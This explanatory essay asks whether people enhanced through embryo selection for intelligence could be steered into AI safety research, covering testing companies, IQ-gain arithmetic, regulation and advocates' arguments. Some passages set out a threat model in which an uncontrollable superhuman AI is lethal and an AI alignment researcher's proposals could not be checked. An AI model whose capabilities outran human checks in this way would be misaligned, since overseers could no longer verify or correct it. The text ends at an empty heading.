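# Who could direct genetically enhanced people into AI safety research

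## The proposal and the decisions it leaves open

Human intelligence amplification is any method of making people, living or not yet born, more intelligent than they would otherwise be. Some of its promoters want it because they expect companies to build AI systems more capable than any person, doubt that anyone alive knows how to control such systems, and hope that more intelligent people could work out how.

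AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, including systems more capable than people. Safety work is research or policy work meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI, and alignment research is one kind of it. Capabilities research makes AI systems more able, whatever its effect on safety. Someone with a gift for mathematics and a computing degree could do either alignment or capabilities research.

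Embryo selection is the method already on sale. Couples who go through in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos. A company tests the DNA of each, and the clinic implants the one whose predicted traits the parents prefer. Companies predict intelligence with a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. Live Science (2026) named Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus as companies that offer such selection. The tests began with disease risk, according to UC Davis's magazine, and some people now claim that the scores can also pick out highly intelligent children. Stephen Hsu, a physicist who co-founded Genomic Prediction, told the *Wall Street Journal* that some of his clients have AI in mind. He said that in their plan "the smarter humans are the ones that make AI safe", a remark The Daily Beast repeated.

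Genetically enhanced people would have to grow up, get an education and choose to work on AI safety before they could help make AI safe. No adult produced by embryo selection for intelligence exists yet, so nobody can observe what work such people take up. The only evidence is by analogy, from people whose careers parents, schools, employers or states tried to direct by other means.

### Why more intelligence, and not just more researchers

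Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which tries to work out how to keep AI from destroying humankind. Mother Jones (2026) reported that he concluded he was not smart enough to do it, and that he does not think anyone alive is. He turned to what he calls reprogenetics, which *New cause area*, his 2026 post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, defines as biotechnology that lets parents make genomic choices for their future children. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, also hopes that smarter people could solve alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for the book he wrote with Nate Soares, describes the problem as probably solvable in principle but far beyond what today's researchers could manage "on the first critical try".

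Much of the advocates' argument depends on the claim that nobody gets a second attempt at controlling a system more capable than people, because a failed first attempt kills everyone who could try again. Capabilities researchers, by contrast, can fail many times, study what went wrong and start again. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), infers that alignment needs theory and foresight where other engineering can rely on experiment. He thinks the shortage is of difficult new ideas, which extra money does not buy.

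One could instead have AI systems do the alignment research. OpenAI hopes for something like this. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, but adds that the company does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's site If Anyone Builds It, replies that an AI able to solve a problem on which the best human researchers are stuck would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and people would have no way of checking whether its proposals were safe. Humans, on this view, at least start out with motives and values that other humans share.

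The premise that nobody alive can solve alignment in time comes from a few people who worked on the problem and got stuck. Their experience gives it some weight, but people often overestimate or underestimate how hard an unsolved problem is.

The advocates want a very large increase in ability. In his *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen asks for many people seven standard deviations above the mean, a level he puts at one person in a trillion, when about eight billion are alive. He thinks genetics can go a good part of the way. Existing polygenic scores explain a little over 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, and the correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, roughly a third. So if scientists could raise an embryo's score by ten standard deviations, IQ should rise by a bit more than three, or about 50 points, which from an average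 starting point is still less than half of the seven he wants. Choosing among a few embryos raises the score by far less than ten standard deviations, and the gains now on sale are correspondingly small. He has in mind future methods that would repeat the selection over many rounds or edit the genome directly. A commenter on one of his later posts objected that nobody knows whether small genetic effects keep adding up so far outside the normal range, and that the side effects would take decades to measure.

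### An illustrative sum

Suppose, though, that the biology works. Call someone whose intelligence others have deliberately raised by biological means, usually before birth, an enhanced person. The number of enhanced people who end up doing safety work is then a product of three factors:

enhanced births × share who enter technical research × share of those who choose safety work

Nobody has data for enhanced people on the second or third factor, so the figures here are invented and only show how the factors combine. Take 10,000 enhanced births. Let 20 per cent enter technical research and let 5 per cent of those choose safety work:

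10,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 100 people

If another 15 per cent of the technical researchers choose capabilities research, 300 people will work there. Quadrupling the births would then put 400 people in safety work and 1,200 in capabilities research. Keeping births at 10,000 and raising the safety share from 5 to 20 per cent would also put 400 people in safety work, but the number in capabilities research would stay at 300, or fall to zero if all the extra safety recruits would otherwise have gone there.

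Greater ability might well raise the second factor, since technical research selects for it, but it has no obvious effect on the third. The same people could also do capabilities research, so if the shares stay fixed, more births would enlarge both fields in proportion. That offers little reassurance to someone who thinks safety and capabilities research are in a race.

An advocate could argue that headcount is the wrong measure because one person with the right idea might be enough, but that person has to be working on the problem. Benson-Tilsen expects wisdom, philosophical insight and persistence to be harder to amplify than intelligence, and he wants the technology used at scale partly so that some enhanced people will have those qualities by chance. If one enhanced researcher in a hundred has them, then in the hypothetical calculation one such person would work on safety and three on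 capabilities.

Benson-Tilsen has argued both for and against the idea that greater intelligence would itself change what people choose to work on. In the 2025 essay he accepts the objection that many of the additional smart people would work on capabilities, but suggests that smarter researchers would more easily see that they were building something lethal. He admits that very clever people can also talk themselves into false beliefs. He is less hopeful in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a 2026 companion piece that collects reasons against his own position. There he argues that very intelligent people may be especially drawn to solitary, technical, puzzle-filled work such as research on more capable AI. That research also pays well and carries status, and the companies doing it have the means to recruit. He notes that people keep entering the field despite widespread warnings, and that enhanced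 children would grow up with the same warnings and the same salaries. This observation is the closest thing to evidence in either essay, and it counts against expecting greater intelligence alone to steer people away from capabilities research.

He also replies that if society sends its cleverest people into dangerous research, that is another hard problem that more intelligence might solve. That may be true, but the first enhanced adults would choose their careers before any of them had solved it.

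### Who decides, and when

Steering means any deliberate attempt by others to influence what work a person takes up, from encouragement to compulsion. Anyone who wanted to steer an enhanced child into safety work would have to do it at one or more of the points below. The years are for a child born in 2026 who attends school and university at the usual ages. The right-hand column describes ordinary practice in countries where people choose their own occupations.

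| Decision | Approximate years | Who holds it today |
|---|---|---|
| Which embryo to implant | 2025–2026 | The parents, who rely on a testing company for the scores and on a clinic for the procedure |
| Upbringing | 2026–2044 | The parents |
| Schooling | 2031–2044 | The parents, within what the state requires and what schools offer; selective schools choose their pupils, and the child's own say grows with age |
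| University place and funding | 2044–2053 | The student, who applies; universities, which admit; families, governments and foundations, which pay |
| First job | 2048–2053 | The graduate and the employer who makes an offer |
| Later moves | From the first job onward | The adult, along with whichever employers and research funders compete for them |

No single party makes all of these decisions. Parents make the longest series of them, but theirs come first, and their legal authority ends when the child turns eighteen. They also can't learn from a polygenic score for intelligence what work the child will want to do. The testing company's role usually ends before the birth. A government or foundation can attach conditions to a student's funding, and an employer can offer a salary, but by then the child is a young adult who can refuse. The last row of the table matters more than its position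 suggests, because a researcher who enters safety work at 27 can leave for a capabilities laboratory at 30. Safety research then stops benefiting from whatever parents and funders spent at the earlier stages.

### The calendar

A child born in 2026 could finish a first degree at about 22, in 2048, and, if she went straight on, a doctorate at about 27, in 2053. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about twenty years before she would finish her first degree. Fortune (2026) described this as a system that could set its own research questions. By its own measurements, the company reached an earlier goal in September 2026, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's follow-up that November, *Research acceleration*, estimated that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) completed 46 per cent of research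 tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23 per cent in March. The company wrote that humans were still central. The 2028 date is one company's target, and a system that met it would not necessarily be the self-improving, world-dominating kind of AI that the advocates fear.

A commenter under *New cause area* argued that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at everything, arrives within fifteen years, enhanced people will come too late, and the effort would be better spent on alignment directly. In an *FAQ* on this objection, Benson-Tilsen agrees that reprogenetics would be "almost totally useless" in that case, but he denies that anyone should be confident that AGI will come so soon. He argues that present systems got most of their skill by copying what humans had already worked out, and that help with coding does not much speed up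 research that depends on new ideas. (OpenAI's September figures are consistent with this in one respect, since high-level planning was only a minimal part of what its agents produced, though success rates are climbing fast.) He also wants governments to pause AGI development, and asks what the pause would be for if nobody used it to prepare a lasting solution. To show that late help can still reduce the risk, he assumes a constant 5 per cent chance each year that AGI arrives. A child born in 2026 would then have about a one in three chance of turning 22 before AGI arrives, and a solution that comes in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the total risk of extinction by about five percentage points. With a 10 per cent yearly chance, the figures fall to about one in ten and one percentage point. These are worked examples, not forecasts, and the gains depend on the enhanced people bringing about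 the solution as adults, which they cannot do if they work in another field.

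## What embryo-selection companies sell and what parents decide

Embryo-testing companies take part only in the choice of embryo, the first of the decisions that could shape an enhanced child's career. In *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, Martschenko and Trejo name two companies that test embryos for intelligence, Nucleus and Herasight. Orchid and Genomic Prediction have focused on disease.

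### One purchase, step by step

A couple who buy from Nucleus, which Kian Sadeghi founded in 2021, start with IVF. The clinic fertilises the eggs and lets the embryos grow for several days. It then takes a few cells from each embryo and sends them to a testing laboratory. The complaint in *Anderson et al v. Genomic Prediction Inc. et al*, a lawsuit against another testing company, describes this step. The laboratory reads the DNA, and software turns the result into scores. Excélsior's *Startup biotecnológica presenta selección genética de embriones; qué dice la ciencia* explains that each score places an embryo on a scale of risk or likelihood for one disease or trait. The couple compare the scores and choose an embryo, and the clinic transfers it to the womb. If it does not implant, they have to choose another.

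Nucleus can score embryos without handling the cells. When the company began doing this in 2025, Genomic Prediction did the laboratory work and reported only on health. Customers who also wanted predictions of height, IQ or handedness could send the raw data to Nucleus, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

Nucleus does not tell parents which embryo to implant. TBPN Digest's *Nucleus Genomics launches embryo IQ and disease screening* (2025), a summary of an interview with Sadeghi, describes this as one way the company avoids regulation as a medical device maker. Nucleus therefore has a legal reason to leave the choice to parents. A clinic doctor interviewed for CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* also saw the decision as the patient's.

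### Prices, and what happens after the birth

Nucleus charged $5,999 at its launch in 2025, when Arthur Caplan and James Tabery attacked the product in Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby*. By that November it charged $8,999 to analyse the full DNA sequence of up to 20 embryos, according to Το Βήμα's *Μωρά «κατά παραγγελία»* (2025). Herasight's NeuroRisk test costs $25,000 for one batch of embryos, or $50,000 for several batches within five years, according to Vesti.bg's *В търсене на „перфектното бебе“*. NeuroRisk screens for rare mutations linked to severe autism, schizophrenia and intellectual disability, and is separate from Herasight's prediction of IQ. Parents using either company also pay for IVF, which Martschenko and Trejo put at tens of thousands of dollars per cycle.

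Parents pay for information about embryos. None of these accounts mentions either company claiming a say in how parents raise the child, or tracking the child after birth. A company that meant to guide these children's careers would at least need to know whether any had been born. In November 2025 Sadeghi said that an advertising campaign had raised sales by 1,700 per cent, but he could not tell Το Βήμα's source whether any couple had yet used the service to choose a child.

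Researchers may eventually follow the children for scientific reasons. The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the main American professional body for fertility doctors, points out in *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025) that nobody can judge the long-term accuracy of the scores until decades have passed. Researchers doing this work would measure how the children turned out, but would have no obvious role in influencing it.

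The scores could still affect how parents raise their children. The same committee worries that parents might encourage some activities and restrict others because of a score, against the child's wishes. Martschenko and Trejo likewise expect parents to demand more of children they selected. Neither prediction comes from a study of such families, but both are plausible, because parents who paid thousands of dollars for a high intelligence score will probably still remember it when the child starts school.

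### How many IQ points selection adds

On 18 September 2026 Sadeghi announced Vitruvian, Nucleus's newest set of predictive models, and claimed that its intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That figure, 14.3 in the white paper behind the claim, which the website Freedom Bunker described in detail, is the expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Couples who skip the test get an average embryo, on average, so the benefit of choosing the top one is half the gap, about 7 points. With five embryos, the benefit is about 5 points.

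A short formula reproduces these figures:

expected gain ≈ E(n) × √R² × s

E(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution, which is how many standard deviations above average the best of n embryos will typically score. R² is the share of the variance in intelligence between siblings that the score explains. Its square root is the correlation between score and intelligence, which is less than one and so reduces the gain. The standard deviation of IQ between siblings is s. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, and about half of the variance is between siblings in the same family, so s is 15 × √0.5, or about 10.6 points.

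Nucleus puts R² at 19 per cent. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54, and the sum is

1.54 × 0.436 × 10.6 ≈ 7.1 points

The table adds smaller batches, and shows what happens if the score accounts for only 5 per cent of the differences between siblings.

| Embryos to choose from | E(n) | Gain if R² is 19% | Gain if R² is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.4 points | 2.8 points |
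| 10 | 1.54 | 7.1 points | 3.6 points |

In 2019 Karavani and colleagues estimated in the journal *Cell* that selection would add about 2.5 IQ points with five embryos and about 3 with ten, which is close to the figures in the last column. The way to calculate the gain has not changed since then, so the disagreement between 3 points and 7 is almost entirely about whether the new scores account for 19 per cent.

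Nucleus's figure has some support. The company trained the score on data from about 500,000 people and tested it on about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large British research database. Siblings are the right people to test on because the embryos in a batch are siblings too. A score can predict well among unrelated people merely because it picks up differences in family wealth or neighbourhood, which don't distinguish one embryo from the next. For example, Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, says the latest score for educational attainment accounts for about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. Herasight, a competitor that has called Nucleus's predictions misleading, claims a gain of 6 to 9 points for its own test. Its score predicts almost 90 per cent as well within families as between them, according to *A new polygenic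 score for intelligence* in Aporia, a magazine sympathetic to the technology.

But these numbers come from the companies selling the service. The "IQ" in Nucleus's white paper is a result on the Biobank's test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and the company reached 19 per cent after adjusting for the test's unreliability. It also tested the score only on siblings of European ancestry, so couples of other ancestries should expect less from it.

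Better scores would increase the gain only to a limited extent. Nucleus says its score already captures about 62 per cent of what common genetic variants contribute to cognitive ability. A perfect score built from those variants would multiply the gain by 1/√0.62, or 1.27, bringing it to about 9 points with ten embryos. *Embryo selection*, an older analysis based on estimates of how much of intelligence common variants explain, gives the same upper bound. This is far below Benson-Tilsen's target of seven standard deviations, or 105 points.

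Most couples will also have fewer than ten embryos to choose from. Spencer Moore, a statistical geneticist at Herasight, and his wife got two viable embryos from IVF. One scored 88 out of 100 for genetic risk on NeuroRisk and the other about 60, and they chose the lower. A couple who choose the healthier embryo this way must accept whatever intelligence score it has. The 7 points apply only to parents who have ten usable embryos and select for intelligence alone.

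### The advertising ruling and the doctors' objection

A week before the Vitruvian announcement, the National Advertising Division (NAD), a self-regulatory body of the American advertising industry, found that Nucleus's marketing had overstated how accurately the company could predict disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). Freedom Bunker reported that NAD found the company's evidence did not show that the test could correctly pick the embryo with the highest IQ from a batch. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) explains that a theoretical average benefit across large groups does not prove that the test can reliably rank four or five real embryos.

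This is consistent with a gain of 7 points. If Nucleus's 19 per cent is correct, then under the same assumptions as the formula, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to be the more intelligent about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. Even the top-scoring embryo of ten would have nearly a one in four chance of falling below the average for its own batch. Such odds produce a real average gain over thousands of families, but they are far too weak to justify a poster that promises a particular couple their smartest child.

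Nucleus replied that NAD's "conclusions cannot be reconciled" and said it would appeal. Freedom Bunker found no ruling on the appeal. Panels of the National Advertising Review Board hear such cases. In another company's appeal that May, over a dietary supplement, a panel upheld NAD's decision and the company agreed to comply (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Review Board Recommends Niagen Modify or Discontinue Certain Tru Niagen*, 2026). If a company neither complies nor appeals, NAD can refer it to government regulators, as it did with a supplement seller in March 2026 (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Refers Iron Rock NAD+ Dietary Supplement Claims*, 2026). NAD only makes recommendations about what Nucleus may claim, so Nucleus could follow all of them and keep selling the test.

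On 8 December 2025, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic embryo screening "nascent and unproven" and said that clinics should not yet offer it to patients. It wanted the screening confined to research under ethical supervision (ASRM, 2025). The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics takes a similar position, quoted in the Center for Genetics and Society's *ACMG*.

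ASRM's committees assessed the prediction of disease, though, not intelligence scores. They placed selection for intelligence, height or eye colour outside reproductive medicine and declined to discuss it further, so their report is weak evidence against the 19 per cent figure. Several of their general warnings also apply to intelligence. Many IVF cycles yield too few embryos for a ranking to matter much, and because one gene can affect several traits, parents who select for one trait may unknowingly change another. MeteoWeb mentions analyses that link selection for educational performance with more bipolar disorder.

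### Selecting for inclination

Ability alone will not lead anyone into safety work, so an advocate might also want to select for a suitable temperament. Some buyers would like that option for their own reasons. Simone and Malcolm Collins are an American couple who campaign for higher birth rates and have publicised their own embryo selection. They say they wish the tests could predict grit, ambition and curiosity (Stachura, 2026, *The “Smarter” Babies of Silicon Valley*).

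The formula works for any trait that a score can predict, but there is no settled figure for how well a score for personality or occupational interests would distinguish siblings. Education is perhaps the closest trait that has a figure, since years of schooling depend partly on persistence and interest. If a curiosity score accounted for 5 per cent of the differences among siblings, as the education score does, choosing the highest-scoring embryo of ten would raise curiosity by about a third of a standard deviation, moving the child from the middle of its potential siblings to roughly the 63rd percentile. The gain could easily be smaller, because curiosity is harder to measure than years of schooling.

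Selecting for a second trait as well would reduce the gain in intelligence. If parents give equal weight to two unrelated scores, the gain in each is about 71 per cent of the gain from selecting on that score alone. With ten embryos, the IQ gain would fall from 7 points to 5.

A more serious difficulty is that parents could not use a polygenic score to select for safety work specifically. Building a score requires DNA and trait measurements from a very large number of people. There are far too few AI safety researchers for that, and what they have in common may well owe more to what they read and whom they met than to their genes. Parents could select only for general traits such as curiosity or ambition, which capabilities labs want as much as safety teams do. Conscientiousness or concern for others might distinguish the two fields better, but that is a guess, since people in capabilities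 research can also believe they are helping humanity.

### Why people buy

The evidence that AI motivates some parents is mostly Stephen Hsu's remark about clients who hope smarter humans will make AI safe. He described them as committed to a long-term eugenics programme, but The Daily Beast's *Silicon Valley Parents Are Spending $50,000 to Screen Embryos for IQ* doesn't name them or give their number. Hsu is in a position to know his own clients, but he benefits if the product sounds important. Stachura writes that followers of the trend often claim their chosen embryos will save the world from AI and climate change, and suspects they say so partly to justify themselves. Neither account describes a parent with a plan for getting the child into safety research.

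Other parents have more ordinary motives. The Daily Beast reports that some want to improve their children's chances of success in a place where top preschools require IQ tests. One Nucleus customer, who paid about $10,000, told CBS News that the aim was a healthy baby. Sellers appeal to these wishes too. In Coast FM's *Genetics testing start-up offers to 'genetically optimise' would-be parents' babies*, Sadeghi describes the "best" use of the science as reducing disease risk, with height as an extra for those interested. Martschenko and Trejo quote Hsu as saying that people would want a tool that tripled their child's chance of getting into MIT. A child who graduated from MIT would be well placed for a job in AI capabilities research.

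Nobody seems to have counted how many buyers have each motive. If health and personal success are the main ones, as these scattered reports suggest, most children selected for intelligence will have parents who don't particularly want them to work in AI safety. The few parents who do want this can raise their child with that aim, but their contract with Nucleus or Herasight doesn't help them.

### What the law lets a state decide

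American law leaves the choice of embryo almost entirely to parents and sellers. Martschenko and Trejo write that the leading companies are based in the United States because the country has no rules on embryo selection, and that little obliges them to disclose the studies behind their scores. In *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Waters, Graham and colleagues (2025) call federal oversight fragmented and inadequate and want Congress to step in. Both groups want the government to restrict embryo selection, but their reasons differ considerably because Waters and colleagues object to the practice much more broadly.

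Britain allows embryo testing only for fatal or especially serious conditions, so a British clinic may screen for Huntington's disease but may not rank embryos by intelligence. Germany and France also ban polygenic selection, according to Martschenko and Trejo, who add that loopholes remain. *The Guardian* reported in December 2025 that British couples were using a loophole to rank their embryos by IQ, height and health. Restrictions on clinics are hard to enforce when a company abroad can work from raw data, as Nucleus did with Genomic Prediction's customers.

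Even a ban without loopholes would only let a state prevent embryo selection. The British government can stop parents from choosing an embryo for its predicted intelligence, and so reduce the number of enhanced births, but its restrictions don't let it choose an embryo for a couple or order them to select one. Benson-Tilsen's principle of genomic liberty, that parents and not the state may choose their children's genomes, would give governments even less power. A government that wanted more safety researchers would have to act later, through schools, scholarships and jobs.

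## What advocates of enhancement say about directing the people it produces

Benson-Tilsen wants intelligence amplification to be open to everyone, including parents whose children will grow up to build more capable AI. In late 2024 he founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to advocate editing the genes of human embryos. According to Mother Jones, his plan rests on the hope that some of the people it produces will understand AGI well enough to keep its goals compatible with human survival. He has written a great deal about who may choose a child's genes, but much less about who may influence what the child later does.

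### Open access and its price

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen assumes that anyone will be able to get amplification technology. He refuses to defend it by promising to offer it only to morally good people, who would use the extra brainpower for good ends. He calls restricted access "largely infeasible" and ethically very fraught.

He thinks that whoever develops an effective method has a strong moral reason to share it, though not necessarily immediately. Withholding it would also start a conflict with the people left out, who would have a fair complaint. Their complaint would be especially strong with reprogenetics, because the techniques that could raise intelligence also prevent disease, so a group that kept them for its own recruits would be withholding medicine from everyone else. A commenter under *New cause area* likewise wanted the technology open to all classes and countries,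 to prevent irreversible inequalities.

In the 2025 essay he signed as tsvibt, Benson-Tilsen also argues that a small group with sole access to a powerful technology might use it to escape society's control, or might start behaving worse once it had the power. He believes most people don't want anyone to build AGI, and that they would be better able to restrain the few who do if amplification reached them too.

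If access is open, nobody can reserve the gains for safety work. In the first section's calculation, the share of technical researchers who choose safety work would still depend on parents, salaries and the children's own tastes. For embryo selection, though, this is a smaller loss than it seems. Even a programme that admitted only the families of committed safety researchers could not count on the children to take up the work, because they might find it dull. Restricting access would achieve far more with a method that worked on adults, because an organiser could check their commitments beforehand.

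### What genomic liberty allows

*The principle of genomic liberty* defines the parents' right as a negative one, a protection against interference by the state and society. Benson-Tilsen lists six kinds of choice that a state could still ban:

- choices that are clearly very unsafe
- choices that remove a core aspect of human nature, such as empathy or curiosity
- choices that do extreme harm to other citizens, such as a genome very likely to produce a psychopath
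- the use of someone's DNA without consent
- choices by parents who are severely incapable of judging what traits to give a child
- choices that permanently and severely impair the child's ability to communicate its state of mind

The exception about communication matters here because the crudest way to direct a person would be to make them obedient from the start. His example is a "supranormally obedient" child, unable to communicate anything it had not been told to communicate. He would let a state ban this because he expects society to learn from enhanced people's own testimony whether their parents chose well, and such a child could not testify. The exception is narrow, so parents who wanted a somewhat agreeable or compliant child would still be protected.

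Genomic liberty also includes what he calls altruistic liberty, a strong right to make well-informed choices aimed at giving a child a life that benefits others. He gives the example of raising the chance that the child will contribute to important scientific advances. A couple hoping for a future safety researcher could therefore select for ability and, as far as the scores allowed, for concern for others. He thinks parents have a moral reason to choose this way but opposes making it a legal duty. Philosophers disagree about whether parents should choose with such a purpose. Altruistic liberty covers only the genome and gives parents no claim on the grown child's career.

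His distrust of governments comes from the history of eugenics, the movement to control reproduction in order to improve a population. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* argues that a decision about a child's genes should belong to someone as close to the child as possible, and that the state is among the parties with the least personal interest in the child's welfare. He would therefore keep it out of the choice almost regardless of how much society might gain. Taken together, the two essays give an answer to most of the things that an organiser might try:

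| Measure | Benson-Tilsen's position |
|---|---|
| The state gives all parents vouchers for reprogenetics | Acceptable |
| The state gives vouchers only to parents who choose a particular trait | Wrong, because subsidies should be neutral between genomic choices |
| A funder or employer makes a scholarship or job depend on a person's genes | Probably wrong; it should test merit instead |
| A clinic tells others what the parents chose | Wrong, and perhaps the law should forbid it |
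| The state compels parents to use the technology | An "egregious violation" of genomic liberty |
| The state produces children itself | Genomic liberty gives it no protection, and international bodies may forbid it |

He says he hasn't thought enough about genetic discrimination, so his position on scholarships and jobs is tentative. If clinics kept the parents' choices private, neither safety organisations nor AI companies would have a list of enhanced children to approach. They would have to look for them as recruiters look for any gifted student, through competitions, examinations and university departments, and would often not know which students had been through selection.

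### The case for leaving enhanced people alone

This troubles Benson-Tilsen less than one might expect, because his argument that amplification reduces the danger does not require anyone to direct the people it produces. He expects more capable researchers to see that AGI would be lethal, and in the 2025 essay he argues that they would find it harder to deceive themselves. People most easily ignore dangers that seem distant and abstract, but a danger seems less abstract to people who understand it better. Nobody can see HIV, yet anyone who knows how it spreads would recoil from a needle that had just been in an infected person's arm. He thinks much more intelligent people would feel the same way about an AI system they could not control.

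He also expects enhanced people's warnings to change other people's minds. Capabilities researchers today can tell themselves that their critics don't understand the technology. That would be harder if a large group of clearly smarter and better-informed people almost all said that nobody should build AGI. The enhanced people wouldn't need to do alignment research to have this effect, and it wouldn't matter much if some of the less gifted ones joined AI companies, as long as the most gifted almost all agreed.

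The essay's other main argument is that enhancement would weaken one motive for building AGI, the hope that it will cure diseases and make everyone richer. If millions of human geniuses were already doing that, there would also be less of a public excuse for taking the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on If Anyone Builds It.

The argument from abundance depends on having millions of geniuses, which would take decades and much larger gains than the 7 points that Nucleus claims for its best case. The other two arguments depend on the most capable people agreeing with Benson-Tilsen about the danger. If he is right, greater intelligence should help them see it, but someone who thinks the danger is uncertain has less reason to expect them all to agree. Even agreement might not be enough, because a researcher can believe that AGI is dangerous and still take a job building it, thinking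 that someone worse would otherwise do it.

### His own list of ways it could go wrong

Benson-Tilsen wrote *HIA and X-risk part 2* to try to doubt his own position. He doesn't believe many of its arguments as he states them, but he says some give him real pause. Several are about who would reach the enhanced people first.

The most likely winners are the companies that train very large AI models, which he thinks may be unusually good at identifying and recruiting enhanced people. If the first large group of enhanced people formed a close community, its members might all go into AGI research instead of spreading across many fields, and the companies might encourage this. He also thinks society seldom rewards choices whose benefits are altruistic and far off, such as doing alignment research or giving up a career in AI development.

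He adds that capabilities research would benefit more from the same people. Its researchers can run many experiments in parallel, and a new training method can be combined with many existing systems. Alignment researchers have to understand most of the known obstacles before they can tell where to look, so extra people tend to duplicate one another's efforts. He concludes that alignment benefits mainly from a few extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research also benefits from a larger number of moderately intelligent ones. If so, the small increases in intelligence that embryo selection offers today would favour capabilities research even if enhanced people split evenly between the two fields.

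He also worries that the first parents to use a controversial technology may be overconfident, impatient with rules and inclined to enlist their children in their own ideologies or causes. He imagines such parents drawing or pressing a child into reckless technology, including AGI. The essay doesn't discuss parents who would enlist a child against AI, though the clients Hsu described might do so, since they expect smarter humans to make AI safe. A ten-year-old whose parents have already chosen her life's work is in much the same position whether they want her to build AGI or work against it.

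Benson-Tilsen suggests that a government willing to force people to use amplification might also force the resulting people to work on AGI. Countries that defied international pressure against amplification might defy limits on AI too. And if one country pursued amplification without sharing it, a rival might hurry to build AGI to keep up. He makes each of these points in a single sentence in a long list, and gives no example of a government with such a plan. A state that could assign enhanced people to AI development could also assign them to safety work, but he doesn't propose this. It would be hard to reconcile with his view that nobody should hold central power over reproduction, since the same state would probably want a say in how many such people there were.

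Some of his worries apply to anyone who tries to steer enhanced people, for any purpose. Society developed its ways of teaching values, making arguments and noticing lies for less intelligent people, so these methods might work less well on extremely intelligent ones. If the public persecuted them, they might become reckless or antisocial. They might also be overconfident and stop taking advice because they were used to being cleverer than everyone around them.

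### The millions who already qualify

A commenter under the same essay objected that about 11 million people already have an IQ above 145, and almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. The commenter gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't, and argued that such people might never have thought about AI ten years ago but no longer have that excuse. The commenter concluded that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with "strategic competence", apparently meaning the ability to recognise what matters most and act on it.

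The count is shaky because it assumes a worldwide average IQ of 100, and another commenter pointed out that test makers set that average using rich, healthy countries. With an average of 90, the number of people above 145 falls to about one million, which is still far more than the number who work on AI safety.

The objection is stronger against the hope that enhanced people will choose safety work unprompted than against the idea that intelligence makes that choice more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 million people have IQs above 145, and that 1,000 of them and 1,000 other people do safety work. Then one in 5,000 of the very intelligent does safety work, compared with about one in 8 million of everybody else. Intelligence would be strongly associated with the choice, but 10,000 enhanced people who chose at the same rate would produce two safety researchers, compared with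 100 in the first section's illustrative calculation.

Benson-Tilsen called this a good question and said he was still thinking it through. He guessed that he would still place a high value on amplification, but also on influencing other traits, through good parenting or through reprogenetics (which he said brought its own ethical difficulties), and on improving the climate of ideas in which enhanced children would grow up. He was conceding that intelligence may not be enough, and that parents and communities would have to supply part of what is missing.

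In the 2025 essay, he had already guessed that some clever children end up in AGI research because of their surroundings: school stifled them, other children bullied them, or they had too few equals and learned to prefer ambitious projects they could do alone. He doesn't know how common this is and says it could be 4 per cent of cases or 40. If there were many more very bright children, they would have one another for company, and he hopes they would grow up wanting to do science together rather than build a machine to do it. He calls this quite speculative, but it suggests that adults could improve enhanced children's surroundings without choosing a career for them.

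### Yudkowsky and Soares's chosen team

Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose, on the If Anyone Builds It website, "a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses" who would guide the world through the transition to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. They accept that any such group might pursue its own ends instead of its assigned ones, and that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They think the problem is manageable if the members start out "visibly altruistic and charitable", their intelligence rises only slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. According to a companion page, people seem to have a chance of telling who is actually kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

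The conditions are hard to combine with genetic engineering before birth, because the parents or the clinic settle an embryo's genome once, before anyone can see whether the person will be altruistic. An institution could get round this by waiting for enhanced children to grow up and then hiring the altruistic ones. It would need many more enhanced people than it had jobs to fill, and those it turned down would be free to work elsewhere.

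Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development first, and say that enhancement cannot succeed alongside a race to build superintelligence. Their enhanced researchers would need years or decades without that pressure. A shutdown would also remove the institution's strongest competitors for these researchers, because the companies that might outbid it would no longer exist.

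A ban wouldn't remove every alternative to safety work. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes large training runs, which need data centres that a government can find, from exploratory research, which someone can do with ordinary computers and conversation. He expects amplification to speed up exploratory research especially, because it depends most on difficult new ideas. An enhanced person who found AGI fascinating could keep working on it after a ban, so the institution would still have to make safety work more attractive to them.

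### Adults who volunteer

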